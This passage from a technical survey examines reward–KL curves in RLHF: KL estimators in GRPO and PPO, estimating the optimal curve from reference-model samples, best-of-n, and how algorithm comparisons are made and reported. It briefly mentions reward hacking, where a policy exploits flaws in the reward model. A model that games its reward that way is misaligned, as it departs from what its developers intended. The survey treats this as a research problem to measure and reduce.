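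GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss, which follows the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) when each response is a single token. Tang and Munos show that this leads to a different optimal policy, with probabilities proportional to π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)/β), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier ternary source at β = 1, this policy gains 0.468 in reward at 0.265 nats, whereas the tilted optimum gains 0.432 at 0.221 nats. The best possible gain at 0.265 nats is 0.475, so using the wrong gradient reduces the gain by only 0.006 here. The larger effect is that the same β produces a different reward and KL.

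k3 in the reward is more dangerous. By the formula above, its average gradient is that of KL(π‖π_ref) minus that of KL(π_ref‖π). Close to the reference model the two nearly cancel, which leaves almost no penalty. Further away, the policy can reduce the penalty by eliminating responses that the reference model still gives, because the subtracted divergence has no upper limit.

Differentiating token by token introduces another error, even with the correct formula for each token. In the example where the policy writes A or B first, the two models agree on the first token, so a token-level loss does not push the policy toward A. But the KL at the next token is 0.020 after A and 0.368 after B. A gradient for the whole response includes this effect of the first token on later ones.

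Tang and Munos tested how much these errors matter by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the MATH dataset of competition problems, with a reward for matching the correct answer. Using k1 in the loss gave the least reward for its KL. Using k3 in the loss produced a reward–KL curve similar to that of the correct token-level gradient. They suggest the curves are similar because KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π) are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference model.

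They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL between them, which was high at the start. Using k3 in the loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient reduced the KL, and gradients for whole responses reduced it faster, especially with variance reduction. This second experiment shows that the choice of gradient matters at high KL, but because it had no reward, it doesn't show how much a wrong choice would lower reward.

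Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with k1 and k3 in each position:

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β tested |
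| k3 in the loss | Wrong, but pulls towards the reference | Stable |

k1 in the reward also gave more accurate models than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the pattern reversed, with 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, also beat k3 in the loss.

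The comparison holds β fixed rather than KL, so these accuracy gains are not evidence of a better frontier. Shah and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as β fell, so some of k1's advantage could come from a weaker effective penalty. That would be consistent with the matching curves in Tang and Munos's experiment. Shah and colleagues examined the policies' entropy and KL(π_ref‖π) and concluded that neither directly explained the difference.

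None of the four configurations has a correct gradient when the responses come from an older policy. Reweighting each whole response would fix this but is very noisy for long responses. According to Tang, Chen and He, *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu et al., 2025) identifies which common implementations are principled and which are biased, including those that neglect the reweighting. In Shah and colleagues' tests with delayed responses, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss remained stable, while training with no KL penalty did not.

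### Does a less noisy gradient improve the frontier?

Amini and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 with reinforcement learning to write positive film reviews. They compared the ordinary sampled gradient of the KL, which is equivalent to putting k1 in the reward, with a Rao-Blackwellized version that averages over every possible next token. Both are unbiased, so any consistent difference should come from noise.

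Across five repeated runs, the ordinary gradient led to widely varying rewards and KL divergences, while the Rao-Blackwellized gradient gave high reward at a reasonable KL every time. Eighteen models were then trained with each gradient, for β between 0.01 and 0.1, and pooled to find the joint frontier, the points that no other point beat on both reward and KL. The Rao-Blackwellized gradient produced 76% of the frontier points, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the gradients were equally good. Among frontier points below 5 nats, it produced 95%.

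Amini and colleagues report that both results are statistically significant in a permutation test, which checks how often randomly reassigning labels would produce such a difference. But the two percentages can't both be shares of a frontier of 36 finished models. With at most 18 models from the new method, 95% would require 18 out of 19, and no whole number of frontier points then gives 76% overall. So the frontier probably includes several checkpoints from each run. Checkpoints from the same run tend to be similar, so the test would exaggerate the significance unless it reassigned whole runs.

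The direction of the result is still plausible, since the less noisy gradient also did better in the repeated runs, but its size may not carry over to larger systems. These runs used batches of 32 and two responses per prompt, which made the gradients noisy, and larger batches would have less noise to remove.

### What a paper should report

A paper should specify which distribution its plotted KL describes by stating the temperature, top-p setting, maximum length and checkpoint, and should confirm that the reward comes from the same distribution. It should report the KL as a total per response in nats, with the mean response length so that readers can convert it to a per-token value. It should also name the estimator, say whether it works on tokens or whole responses, mention any clipping, and identify the software that computed each model's probabilities. Both k1 and the Rao-Blackwellized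 estimator are sensible choices for the KL axis, and a large disagreement between them is a sign of a bug or too few samples.

The number of prompts matters more than the number of responses to each. Tang, Chen and He's bound on the sampling error has one term that shrinks only with more prompts. Suppose the true KL has a standard deviation of 3 nats across prompts, and the log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.6 nats across responses to the same prompt. One response to each of 500 prompts gives a standard error of 0.21 nats. Ten responses to each of 50 prompts, also 500 in total, give 0.45 nats. Error bars should therefore treat the prompt as the unit of sampling. Comparisons between two algorithms should use the same prompts, so that differences between prompts largely cancel.

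Selecting the best points for the empirical frontier also introduces bias, because a policy whose KL was underestimated by chance is more likely to be selected. Researchers should therefore measure the selected policies again on new prompts and responses before drawing the curve.

β alone doesn't specify the penalty used in a training run, so a paper should also state which estimator the code used, whether it entered the reward or the loss, and whether the code summed or averaged it over tokens. The public training libraries veRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL all support k1 in the reward, and Shah and colleagues list the settings that select it.

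## Estimating the best achievable curve for a real language model

A developer can estimate the optimal curve for a real model before training anything, using only the reference model's responses and their reward scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple worked out the method in May 2026 and tried it on two models. It works well at low KL. At high KL, the number of responses limits the estimate, and the estimated curve becomes hard to tell apart from best-of-n.

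### Weighting the reference model's responses

The tilted optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z. Its expected reward is therefore a weighted average over the reference model's own responses, E_ref[r·exp(r/β)/Z]. The weights average 1, so subtracting the reference model's mean reward leaves a covariance:

gain = Cov_ref(r, exp(r/β)/Z).

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive this covariance formula as a usable form of the Jeffreys identity, which requires samples from the optimum. The formula also holds when the measured reward differs from the one in the weights, and they use this property to study proxy rewards.

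Suppose the reference model writes n responses to a prompt, with rewards r_1 to r_n. Let Ẑ be the average of exp(r_i/β), and let q_i be response i's share of the total weight, exp(r_i/β) divided by the sum over all n responses. The two estimates are

estimated gain = Σ q_i·r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n)/n

estimated KL = (1/β)·Σ q_i·r_i − log Ẑ.

The KL formula works because the log ratio of the optimal policy to the reference model is r/β − log Z, and weighting the sampled responses by their shares q_i approximates an average over the optimal policy's responses.

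Take four responses with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the values of exp(r/β) are 1, 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which average 3.027. The weighted mean reward is 1.445 and the plain mean is 0.75, so the estimated gain is 0.695. The estimated KL is 1.445 − log 3.027, or 0.338 nats. The same four responses give a point for every other β:

| β | Shares of the weight | Estimated gain | Estimated KL |
|---|---|---|---|
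| 1 | 0.083, 0.083, 0.225, 0.610 | 0.695 | 0.338 |
| 0.5 | 0.016, 0.016, 0.115, 0.853 | 1.072 | 0.872 |
| 0.1 | 0.000, 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 1.250 | 1.386 |

The developer averages both estimates over a set of prompts at each β, because the best policy uses the same β for every prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true values as n grows, if the averages involved are finite.

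### The experiment on two models

The safety experiment used Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on conversations, with prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to draw out harmful answers. The reward model was trained on people's safety preferences. The summarization experiment used Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the Reddit TL;DR dataset, with a reward model of the same size.

They drew 10,000 responses to each prompt and varied β from 0.01 to 10 to trace the curve. For best-of-n, they varied n from 1 to 10,000 and estimated the KL with Beirami and colleagues' estimator. The sweeps covered 13 runs each of PPO and GRPO on BeaverTails, and 15 each on TL;DR. They left out DPO because it has no explicit reward model.

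| Largest reward gain | BeaverTails, up to 9.14 nats | TL;DR, up to 7.96 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is close to the best achievable curve at every KL. They report that PPO and GRPO were well below that curve at every KL tested, which they take as a sign of a structural limitation in current reinforcement-learning methods.

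The table lists each method's largest gain at any KL, so the differences between its rows are not reward gaps. The estimated limit reaches 2.764 at the right edge of the plot, whereas some training runs levelled off at a lower KL. Suppose the BeaverTails limit were an exact square-root function of KL ending at that point, and the best GRPO run had reached 2.117 at 6 nats. The run's reward gap would then be 0.12, although the difference between the table's rows is 0.65.

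The main figure shows a weaker PPO run on TL;DR than the table does, because Monteiro Paes and colleagues left the two best runs (0.214 and 0.212) out of the figure for being too noisy. The next best run reached 0.187, which is 48% of the estimated limit, compared with 55% for the best run.

On BeaverTails, the results are also too close to rank PPO and GRPO. Their best runs differ by 0.033, but two GRPO runs with identical listed settings differ by 0.195 (2.104 and 1.909).

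### The log n ceiling

With n responses, the estimated KL can never exceed log n. Taking the logarithm of a response's share gives log q_i = r_i/β − log Ẑ − log n, and averaging this with the shares as weights gives

estimated KL = log n + Σ q_i·log q_i.

No share is greater than 1, so the sum is never positive and the estimate never exceeds log n. It reaches log n only if one response has all the weight. This bound doesn't depend on the model, the reward or β. In the example with four responses, the bound is log 4, or 1.386 nats, and the estimate at β = 0.1 is almost equal to it. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) studies the same estimator in this second form and states the same bound.

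For 10,000 responses, the ceiling is 9.21 nats. The BeaverTails curve ends at 9.14, about what the formula gives if one response per prompt has 99% of the weight and another has the rest. The right end of that curve is therefore estimated from roughly one response per prompt. The TL;DR curve ends at 7.96 nats, 1.25 below the ceiling, which corresponds to weight spread evenly over three or four responses.

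The BeaverTails curve thus ends where it does mostly because of the sample size. The true curve could keep rising well beyond 9.14 nats, and a training run could follow it there. Extending the estimate to 20 nats would take at least 485 million responses per prompt.

The estimated reward also has a ceiling, because no weighted average of a sample's rewards can exceed the highest one. The table shows how much this matters if the rewards are normally distributed. Gains are in standard deviations of the reward.

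| Responses | Ceiling on KL | Highest estimated gain, on average | Best possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

Even with 10,000 responses, the end of the estimated curve is about 10% too low. Monteiro Paes and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data, where curves estimated from 10 or 100 responses per prompt systematically understated the achievable reward and stopped too early.

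### The estimated curve as a form of best-of-n

Drawing n responses and returning response i with probability q_i is the smoothed best-of-n method described earlier. Its expected reward exactly equals the average of Σ q_i·r_i over repeated samples. Phan and colleagues prove that the method's KL from the reference model is at most the average estimated KL. In their test with eight possible responses, where they could compute the method's KL exactly, the average estimate stayed close to it.

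On average, therefore, an estimated point has the reward of smoothed best-of-n and a KL at least as large as that policy's true KL. Smoothed best-of-n is an ordinary policy, so it can't lie above the optimal curve, and neither can the average estimated point. This is why small samples give a curve that is too low.

The 10% success example shows the size of the error. At β = 0.455, the true optimum gains 0.4 at 0.511 nats. A sample of ten responses contains no correct answer 35% of the time, which makes the estimated gain and KL both zero. Averaged over all possible samples, the estimated gain is 0.284 and the estimated KL is 0.343 nats. The best possible gain at that KL is 0.317.

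The connection with smoothed best-of-n also weakens the main result about best-of-n. At the right end of the curve, β is so low that smoothed best-of-10,000 almost always returns the highest-scoring response, as ordinary best-of-10,000 does. The estimated limit and best-of-n must then have nearly the same reward, whatever the true optimum is. Monteiro Paes and colleagues don't discuss this problem, which is an inference from their formulas and Phan and colleagues' analysis.

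The agreement could be misleading when rewards have a long upper tail. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-10,000 gains 8.79 at 8.21 nats, which falls 18% short of the best possible gain at that KL, 10.67. A curve estimated from 10,000 responses would end at an average gain of 8.79 and reach it only at about 9.21 nats, so best-of-10,000 would appear slightly above the estimated limit.

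The agreement on the left of the plot is evidence that best-of-n is near-optimal for moderate n on these two tasks. Best-of-100 uses at most 3.6 nats, and at that KL a sample of 10,000 usually contains many of the responses that the optimal policy upweights. Best-of-n could have fallen visibly short there, as it would with exponential rewards, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that it didn't. Their experiment doesn't support the same conclusion for n close to 10,000.

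### How many responses are enough

Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that around 1,000 responses per prompt are enough, because the curves from 1,000 and 10,000 responses nearly overlap over most of the KL range. However, the curve from 1,000 responses can't extend past 6.91 nats, so the two can't overlap in the last 2.2 nats of the BeaverTails plot.

A theorem on importance sampling helps judge how far along the curve a sample is reliable. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that reweighting samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another takes roughly e^KL samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the source. The result holds for exact weights and for weights normalized by their own sum, as here. A typical response from the tilted optimum is about e^KL times as likely under the optimum as under the reference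 model, so a sample much smaller than e^KL probably misses the responses that matter most. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the theorem to rare events, also describes e^KL as the critical sample size.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's exponent includes a margin that depends on how much the log ratio varies under the optimum, so 10,000 responses may be too few at 9.14 nats, even though e^KL is only about 9,300. For normal rewards, the log ratio's standard deviation at 9.14 nats is 4.3 nats, and a margin of one standard deviation raises the requirement to about 670,000 responses. By the same rule, 10,000 responses are enough up to about 5.8 nats and 1,000 up to about 4.1. These figures are rough because the theorem fixes only the order of magnitude and real rewards may not be normal.

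Extra samples beyond the threshold may reduce the error only slowly. The error bound in *Beyond exponential tilting* is proportional to the inverse fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples. The actual error may fall faster than the bound.

An estimate can look stable even when the sample is too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging convergence by the variance observed in the sample. The confidence bands in the Apple experiment have a similar weakness because they come from bootstrapping, which resamples the existing data and so can't account for high-reward responses missing from it.

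Suppose a reference model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts. A sample of 10,000 attempts would have about a 90% chance of containing no correct answer. In that case, the estimated limit would be a gain of zero at every β, with no visible uncertainty. A policy that learned to solve the problem would appear far above this limit, although its true KL would be at least 11.5 nats if it solved the problem every time. The method is therefore least useful for predicting what training can do on problems that the reference model almost never solves.

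Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators converge slowly at small β and leave better ones to future work. A better estimator could draw responses from a distribution closer to the optimum, as the sequential Monte Carlo method described earlier does. Their results also cover only the KL-regularized objective, so the curve doesn't apply to training that uses other divergences, win rates or a per-token KL.

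### The points for PPO and GRPO

Sampling error in the estimated curve is unlikely to explain why PPO and GRPO fell below it. The estimate is too low on average, so the true reward gaps are probably larger than the plotted ones, especially at high KL. Choosing the best runs from the sweeps also favours the trained policies.

Errors in the measured KL are harder to rule out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say how they obtained the KL for the estimated limit and for best-of-n, but not for PPO and GRPO. For those two, they don't name an estimator or say whether the values came from training logs or from new responses generated at each checkpoint.

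Sampling temperature is one possible source of error. The paper's tables list a setting T for the PPO runs, presumably the temperature, which is below 1 in 22 of the 28 runs. If the training code applied this temperature to both the policy and the reference model, the logged KL in those 22 runs measures the distance from a sharpened version of the reference model. The estimated curve starts from the distribution that produced the 10,000 responses, and the paper doesn't give a temperature for those. A PPO point and the curve might therefore use different starting distributions, which would make the vertical distance between them hard to interpret.

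As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment, and the follow-up work is mainly theoretical. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) cites the Apple paper but instead studies how much alignment at inference time can reduce performance on some other measure. It gives tighter bounds on that loss than KL does.

A replication could remove most of the built-in agreement by estimating the curve from many more responses than the largest n used for best-of-n, such as 10,000 responses for n up to 100. It could also draw separate responses for the curve and for best-of-n, and recompute the KL of every trained checkpoint at the temperature used for the reference model.

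## Comparing trained algorithms on the plot

In the Apple experiment, PPO and GRPO both fell below the estimated optimal curve, but they were too close together to rank. Researchers who propose a new training algorithm usually compare empirical frontiers directly, without the optimal curve, and claim that their algorithm dominates its rivals. That claim can be wrong if they traced the curves in different ways, measured KL from different models, tuned one algorithm more thoroughly than another, or picked a few lucky runs.

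### Ways of tracing a curve

A curve can come from a series of checkpoints, a sweep of β, or one finished model sampled at different temperatures. These three methods usually give different curves, even for the same algorithm.

With perfect optimization, every finished run lands on the optimal curve, because it ends at the tilted optimum for its β, but its intermediate checkpoints need not lie on the curve. For example, if training on the earlier pair of hard and easy prompts, with base success rates of 10% and 90%, follows the exact gradient with a separate parameter for each prompt, a run without a KL penalty reaches 50% on the hard prompt when the easy one is at 95.4%. Its average success rate is then 0.727 at a KL of 0.265 nats, while the best possible average at that KL is 0.733. The run falls short because the gradient is strongest on prompts with success rates near 50%, so too much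 of the KL comes from the hard prompt.

That loss is small, but real training adds noise. Checkpoints from one run share a random seed, so a lucky seed raises the whole curve. In a β sweep, each point comes from a separate run with its own noise, which makes the curve more jagged but less likely to be too high or too low everywhere.

For some algorithms, β doesn't determine a finished run's position on the plot. A theorem in *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei et al., 2026) implies that, for a family of GRPO variants with unlimited samples and exact optimization, each round keeps the reference model's responses that score above the previous policy's average and drops the rest. Repeating this leads to the highest possible reward whatever β is. A β sweep of finished runs would therefore put every point in the same place, and only checkpoints would trace a curve. That curve can be well below the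 optimum. If rewards are normally distributed, the first round gains 0.80 standard deviations at 0.693 nats, while the best possible gain at that divergence is 1.18.

Varying the temperature requires no further training, but it changes more than the trade-off between reward and KL. For example, a high temperature moves the policy towards a uniform distribution. The table shows the effect of different temperatures on the ternary source's tilted optimum for β = 1, which is exactly on the curve at a temperature of 1.

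| Temperature | Reward gain | KL in nats | Best possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.589 | 0.427 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 0.432 | 0.221 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.316 |
| Very high | 0.123 | 0.070 | 0.240 |

At very high temperatures, the policy picks each of the three tokens equally often, so the curve never returns to the reference model. A perfectly trained policy can therefore look inefficient on a temperature sweep.

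### Comparisons from 2023 and 2024

In an influential early comparison from the 2023 DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews positively, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward and labelling preference pairs with its scores. They pooled checkpoints from runs at several settings. DPO's frontier was above PPO's, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. That version of PPO had better information than DPO and the same tilted optimum, so it probably fell short because its runs optimized the objective less well. Longer training might have helped, since Ziegler and colleagues found that it closed most of PPO's gap on their own sentiment task.

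By contrast, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found later that year, in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, that DPO reached higher rewards than PPO but was less efficient in KL. They used online DPO, with a reward model making the comparisons. The tasks and models also differed, so the two results are compatible, but it is hard to conclude from them that DPO dominates PPO in general.

P3O, proposed by Wu and colleagues, trains on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Unlike PPO, it makes the same updates if a constant is added to all of a prompt's rewards, and it needs no value model. They traced each reward–KL curve by testing checkpoints every 500 gradient steps. On Reddit summaries, with a 6-billion-parameter model and 200 test prompts, online DPO needed 25% more KL than P3O to reach the same reward. On question answering, with models of 1 billion and 6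 billion parameters and 280 test prompts, they report that P3O's frontiers strictly dominated those of PPO and DPO.

P3O has two versions, which clip updates differently. On question answering, Wu and colleagues compare one version with PPO and the other with DPO. On summaries, they leave out the version with the worse trade-off. They had no second version of PPO or DPO to choose from.

They also say that a straight line fits the summarization curves well. If the line starts at the reference model, this is a poor result for every algorithm on the plot. By the earlier mixing argument, choosing at random between the reference model and the final policy does at least as well as the line, so the intermediate checkpoints are no better than this mixture. A concave optimal curve would be well above them.

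DPO's extra KL may have done some harm. On question answering, responses from DPO's highest-reward checkpoint beat those from P3O's on reward 49.5% of the time, but only 45.4% of the time according to GPT-4.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LIRE*, traced their curves by varying the temperature. LIRE trains on several scored responses to each prompt without generating new ones, and its objective has no explicit KL penalty. The plot compares it with PPO and a model fine-tuned on good responses, using Anthropic's dialogue dataset. LIRE had a much higher win rate than PPO over the same range of KL. The plot omits DPO, which would have been a stronger baseline. In the overall results on this dataset, LIRE won 76.5% of comparisons with human-written responses, DPO 72.8% and PPO 63.6%. Zhu and colleagues took most of the baselines' settings from the official code and say they ran no grid search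 for LIRE. That limits the advantage from tuning, though published settings may suit some algorithms better than others on a new task.

Also in 2024, Ji, Lu and colleagues argued in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that DPO reaches only a compromised version of the tilted optimum in practice. When a network can't match the optimum exactly, DPO tends to spread probability over everything the optimum favours, even if this also raises the probability of worse responses. Their algorithm, EXO, aims for the same solution as reinforcement learning, which minimizes KL(π‖π*_β).

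EXO minimizes the reverse KL divergence between its policy and the tilted optimum, which by the gap identity also determines the reward gap. In the earlier three-action bandit, the policy that uses only one of the two good actions is closer to the tilted optimum than DPO's uniform policy in reverse KL, but much further from it in forward KL. An algorithm like EXO therefore has an advantage on a reward–KL plot, though its outputs may be less varied.

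### DAR and its KL axis

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, swept β on three datasets and report that their algorithm consistently dominates the frontier. They argue that PPO's two restraints, the KL penalty and the clipping that keeps each update close to the current policy, π_t, conflict more and more as training goes on. Their algorithm, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), combines them in one penalty,

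β·[α·KL(π‖π_ref) + (1 − α)·KL(π‖π_t)],

and fine-tunes the policy on its own responses, with more weight on those that earn a high reward.

They trained Qwen2-7B to summarize Reddit posts and to give helpful and harmless answers, and used a larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, to score the responses. Each point on the plot averages 1,000 evaluations. The search ranges include four values of β for DAR, six for GRPO, and five each for PPO and RLOO, a method that uses the policy's other responses to the same prompt as a baseline. The curves are quadratic fits with three free coefficients, so four points barely constrain their shape.

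The bigger problem is that, for DAR, He and colleagues plot the combined KL used in the penalty, with α = 0.1, on the horizontal axis instead of the KL from the reference model. Each update is small, so the evaluated policy is normally close to π_t and its KL from π_t is almost zero. The plotted value is then about a tenth of the KL from the reference model. A DAR policy 20 nats from the reference would appear at about 2 nats, while the baselines are plotted at their full KL. The plot therefore can't establish that DAR achieves more reward for the same KL.

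They explain DAR's advantage by saying that the combined penalty lets the policy explore responses that the reference model hardly supports, but their formula for the exact solution suggests a different explanation. Each exact update produces a policy proportional to π_ref^α·π_t^(1−α)·exp(A/β), where A is the reward minus the current policy's average. If the updates start from the reference model, every policy they produce is an ordinary tilted optimum, with an effective coefficient that is β after one update and falls towards αβ as updates accumulate. With their default settings of α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the coefficient falls from 0.05 towards 0.005, in units of the scaled rewards. Exact DAR would therefore move further along the same optimal curve, not above it. It could still beat PPO in practice by being easier to optimize.

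PPO with the combined penalty reached a mean reward of 9.52 on helpfulness prompts, compared with 9.07 for standard PPO. But the two versions differed in more than the penalty. The new version had a learning rate three times as high and made one pass over each batch instead of four. Its search also covered 25 combinations of α and β, while standard PPO's covered five values of β.

DAR's higher rewards are better supported than its lower KL. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models' responses with the reference model's, for three seeds of each algorithm. On summaries, DAR beat the reference model in 98.3% of comparisons, and GRPO, the strongest rival, did so in 83.0%. Results varied by about one percentage point between seeds, so variation between seeds can't explain this difference. On harmlessness, the two were nearly equal, at 85.8% and 85.5%. These figures come from each algorithm's best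 checkpoint, and the checkpoints weren't matched for KL.

### RGPO and single points

In *Beyond Importance Sampling*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) claim dominance on less evidence. Their algorithm, Rejection-Gated Policy Optimization (RGPO), replaces PPO's clipping with a smooth gate that limits the influence of responses whose probability has changed a lot. RGPO also penalizes KL from both the previous policy and the reference model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, with three seeds per algorithm, and averaged results over iterations 300 to 400.

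| Algorithm | Reward | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.211 ± 0.046 | 0.434 ± 0.054 |
| GRPO | 0.236 ± 0.023 | 0.778 ± 0.153 |
| RGPO | 0.243 ± 0.056 | 0.364 ± 0.019 |

RGPO has the highest mean reward and the lowest mean KL, so its point dominates the other two, but one point per algorithm can't show that RGPO's whole reward–KL curve dominates. Its reward leads over PPO (0.032, standard error 0.042) and GRPO (0.007, standard error 0.035) are both smaller than their standard errors. Its KL is lower than PPO's by about two standard errors, which is weak evidence with three seeds.

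Sun and colleagues say that all three seeds confirm the result. But if the ± values are standard deviations across seeds, RGPO can't have earned a higher reward than GRPO on every seed when the two are paired by seed. RGPO's average lead is 0.007, so if it led on all three seeds, no single lead could be larger than 0.021. Adding leads that small to GRPO's three rewards could not raise the standard deviation from 0.023 to RGPO's 0.056.

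GRPO and RGPO differ clearly in KL because GRPO was trained without its usual penalty for diverging from the reference model, while PPO and RGPO both used a penalty coefficient of 0.05. GRPO's KL was still rising when training ended, so its position on the plot depends on the chosen stopping point.

GRPO's KL was about 0.25 after the first iteration, which is surprisingly high for one update at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. A constant measurement error, like the software mismatch described earlier, could produce this. But DPO finished at only 0.079, so the same error can't have affected every algorithm equally. If these are whole-response values, PPO's KL is about the same as that of best-of-3, which is 0.432 nats by the formula, so best-of-3 would have been a useful baseline.

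### Online and offline training

Ordinary DPO is an offline algorithm, because it doesn't train on new responses from its own policy. In tests by He and colleagues with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, offline DPO won 75.5% of comparisons with the reference model, averaged over the three datasets, and online DPO won 83.6% with the same β of 0.1. Their conclusion that all the online methods beat the offline ones holds for the online preference methods but not for PPO, which is also online. On helpfulness, PPO won 80.6%, compared with 81.3% for offline DPO and 86.5% for SimPO, another offline method.

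These results don't include KL, so online DPO may have done better only because it moved further from the reference model. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, online DPO had the highest reward and KL. Sun and colleagues report a KL but no reward for offline DPO, although they could have scored its responses with their reward model after training.

Some methods combine both kinds of data. Haldar and colleagues add a loss on existing preference pairs to their online training. They report that this reduced reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model. Such a method may fall below the frontier without being worse, because the highest points on the plot could belong to the policies that exploit the reward model most.

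### How the best run can reverse a ranking

Suppose algorithms A and B both finish at 10 nats. A's true average reward is 2.00 and B's is 1.95. Rewards vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and no setting is better than any other. The researchers try five settings of A and 25 of B, run each setting once, and report the best run of each algorithm.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True average reward | 2.00 | 1.95 |
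| Runs | 5 | 25 |
| Expected reward of the best run | 2.12 | 2.15 |

B now appears better by 0.03, although it is worse by 0.05. The run counts in this example are the sizes of the search ranges for PPO with and without the combined penalty. In practice, settings affect the score, so a larger search may also find a better setting. A reader can't tell from the best score alone how much of an improvement comes from the setting and how much from luck.

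A claim about algorithm B requires training its chosen setting again with new seeds, and those runs would average 1.95. Testing B's best model again on new prompts is not enough, because a lucky seed may have produced a model that really does earn 2.15. A developer who only wants one good model can still use it.

An empirical frontier selects the best point near each KL, so more runs or checkpoints raise it even if the algorithm stays the same. This affects most papers that introduce an algorithm, because researchers usually spend more time on their own method than on the methods they compare it with.

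### A fair comparison

1. Start every algorithm from the same reference model, and use the same reward, test prompts, response limit and sampling settings.
2. Measure every policy's KL from that reference model with the same estimator, even if an algorithm uses a different penalty in training.
3. Give each algorithm the same tuning effort, counted in runs or computation, and publish the settings tried.
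4. Choose settings with one group of seeds and prompts, then train again with new seeds and test on new prompts.
5. Compare rewards at the same KL, within the range that all the algorithms reached.
6. Include best-of-n as a baseline.

Runs rarely finish at the same KL, so comparing them usually requires interpolation. A straight line between two policies from the same algorithm does not overstate the achievable reward, because a random mixture of the two does at least as well. Suppose A reaches a reward of 1.6 at 6 nats and 2.2 at 12 nats, while B reaches 1.8 at 9 nats. A's line passes through 1.9 at 9 nats, so A leads by 0.1. This argument does not justify extending a curve beyond its last point.

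Separate error bars for reward and KL can exaggerate the uncertainty about an algorithm's efficiency, because runs that move further from the reference model usually also get higher reward. Suppose three seeds of one algorithm finish at 8, 10 and 12 nats with rewards of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and the curve's slope in this range is 0.1 per nat. Moving each point along the slope to 10 nats gives a reward of 2.0 for all three, so the seeds are equally efficient. Researchers should therefore adjust each seed's reward to a common KL before calculating the spread.

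Detecting a small difference between two algorithms takes many seeds. If adjusted rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.08 with three seeds per algorithm. For a true difference of 0.05 to be twice its standard error, each algorithm would need 32 seeds. Few researchers can run that many on a large model, so with three seeds they should claim only large differences.

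### Efficiency in samples and computation

The plot doesn't show how much compute or data training takes, just as it doesn't show how much compute best-of-n uses at inference. Two algorithms can therefore have the same frontier even if one needs five times as many responses to reach it. In the summarization experiment by Wu and colleagues, online DPO converged faster than P3O but used more KL for the same reward. He and colleagues report that DAR converged with half as many annotations as the online preference methods, an advantage that doesn't depend on its true KL.

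Algorithms trained for the same number of steps can also use different amounts of compute. P3O generates two responses to each prompt, while DAR, GRPO and RLOO generated four in the experiments on Qwen2-7B. PPO trains an extra value model. To compare efficiency in compute, a researcher could pick a KL, such as 10 nats, and plot each algorithm's reward at that KL against the number of responses generated or the computing time used in training.

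When runs stop early, slow learning is hard to distinguish from inefficient use of KL. An algorithm that learns slowly may be below the frontier after 400 iterations and on it after 4,000. Before calling an algorithm inefficient in KL, researchers should train it for longer and check whether its reward at a fixed KL is still rising.

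## Plotting gold reward instead of the trained reward

Most of the comparisons so far scored policies with the same reward that trained them. On these plots, the optimal curve never falls, and a policy closer to the curve has done its task better. Neither is guaranteed when an algorithm trains on a proxy and the vertical axis shows gold reward, the score treated as ground truth. Gold reward can rise, peak and fall below its starting value as KL grows, and the policy with the most proxy reward at a given KL can have the least gold reward.

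### A reward model in place of people

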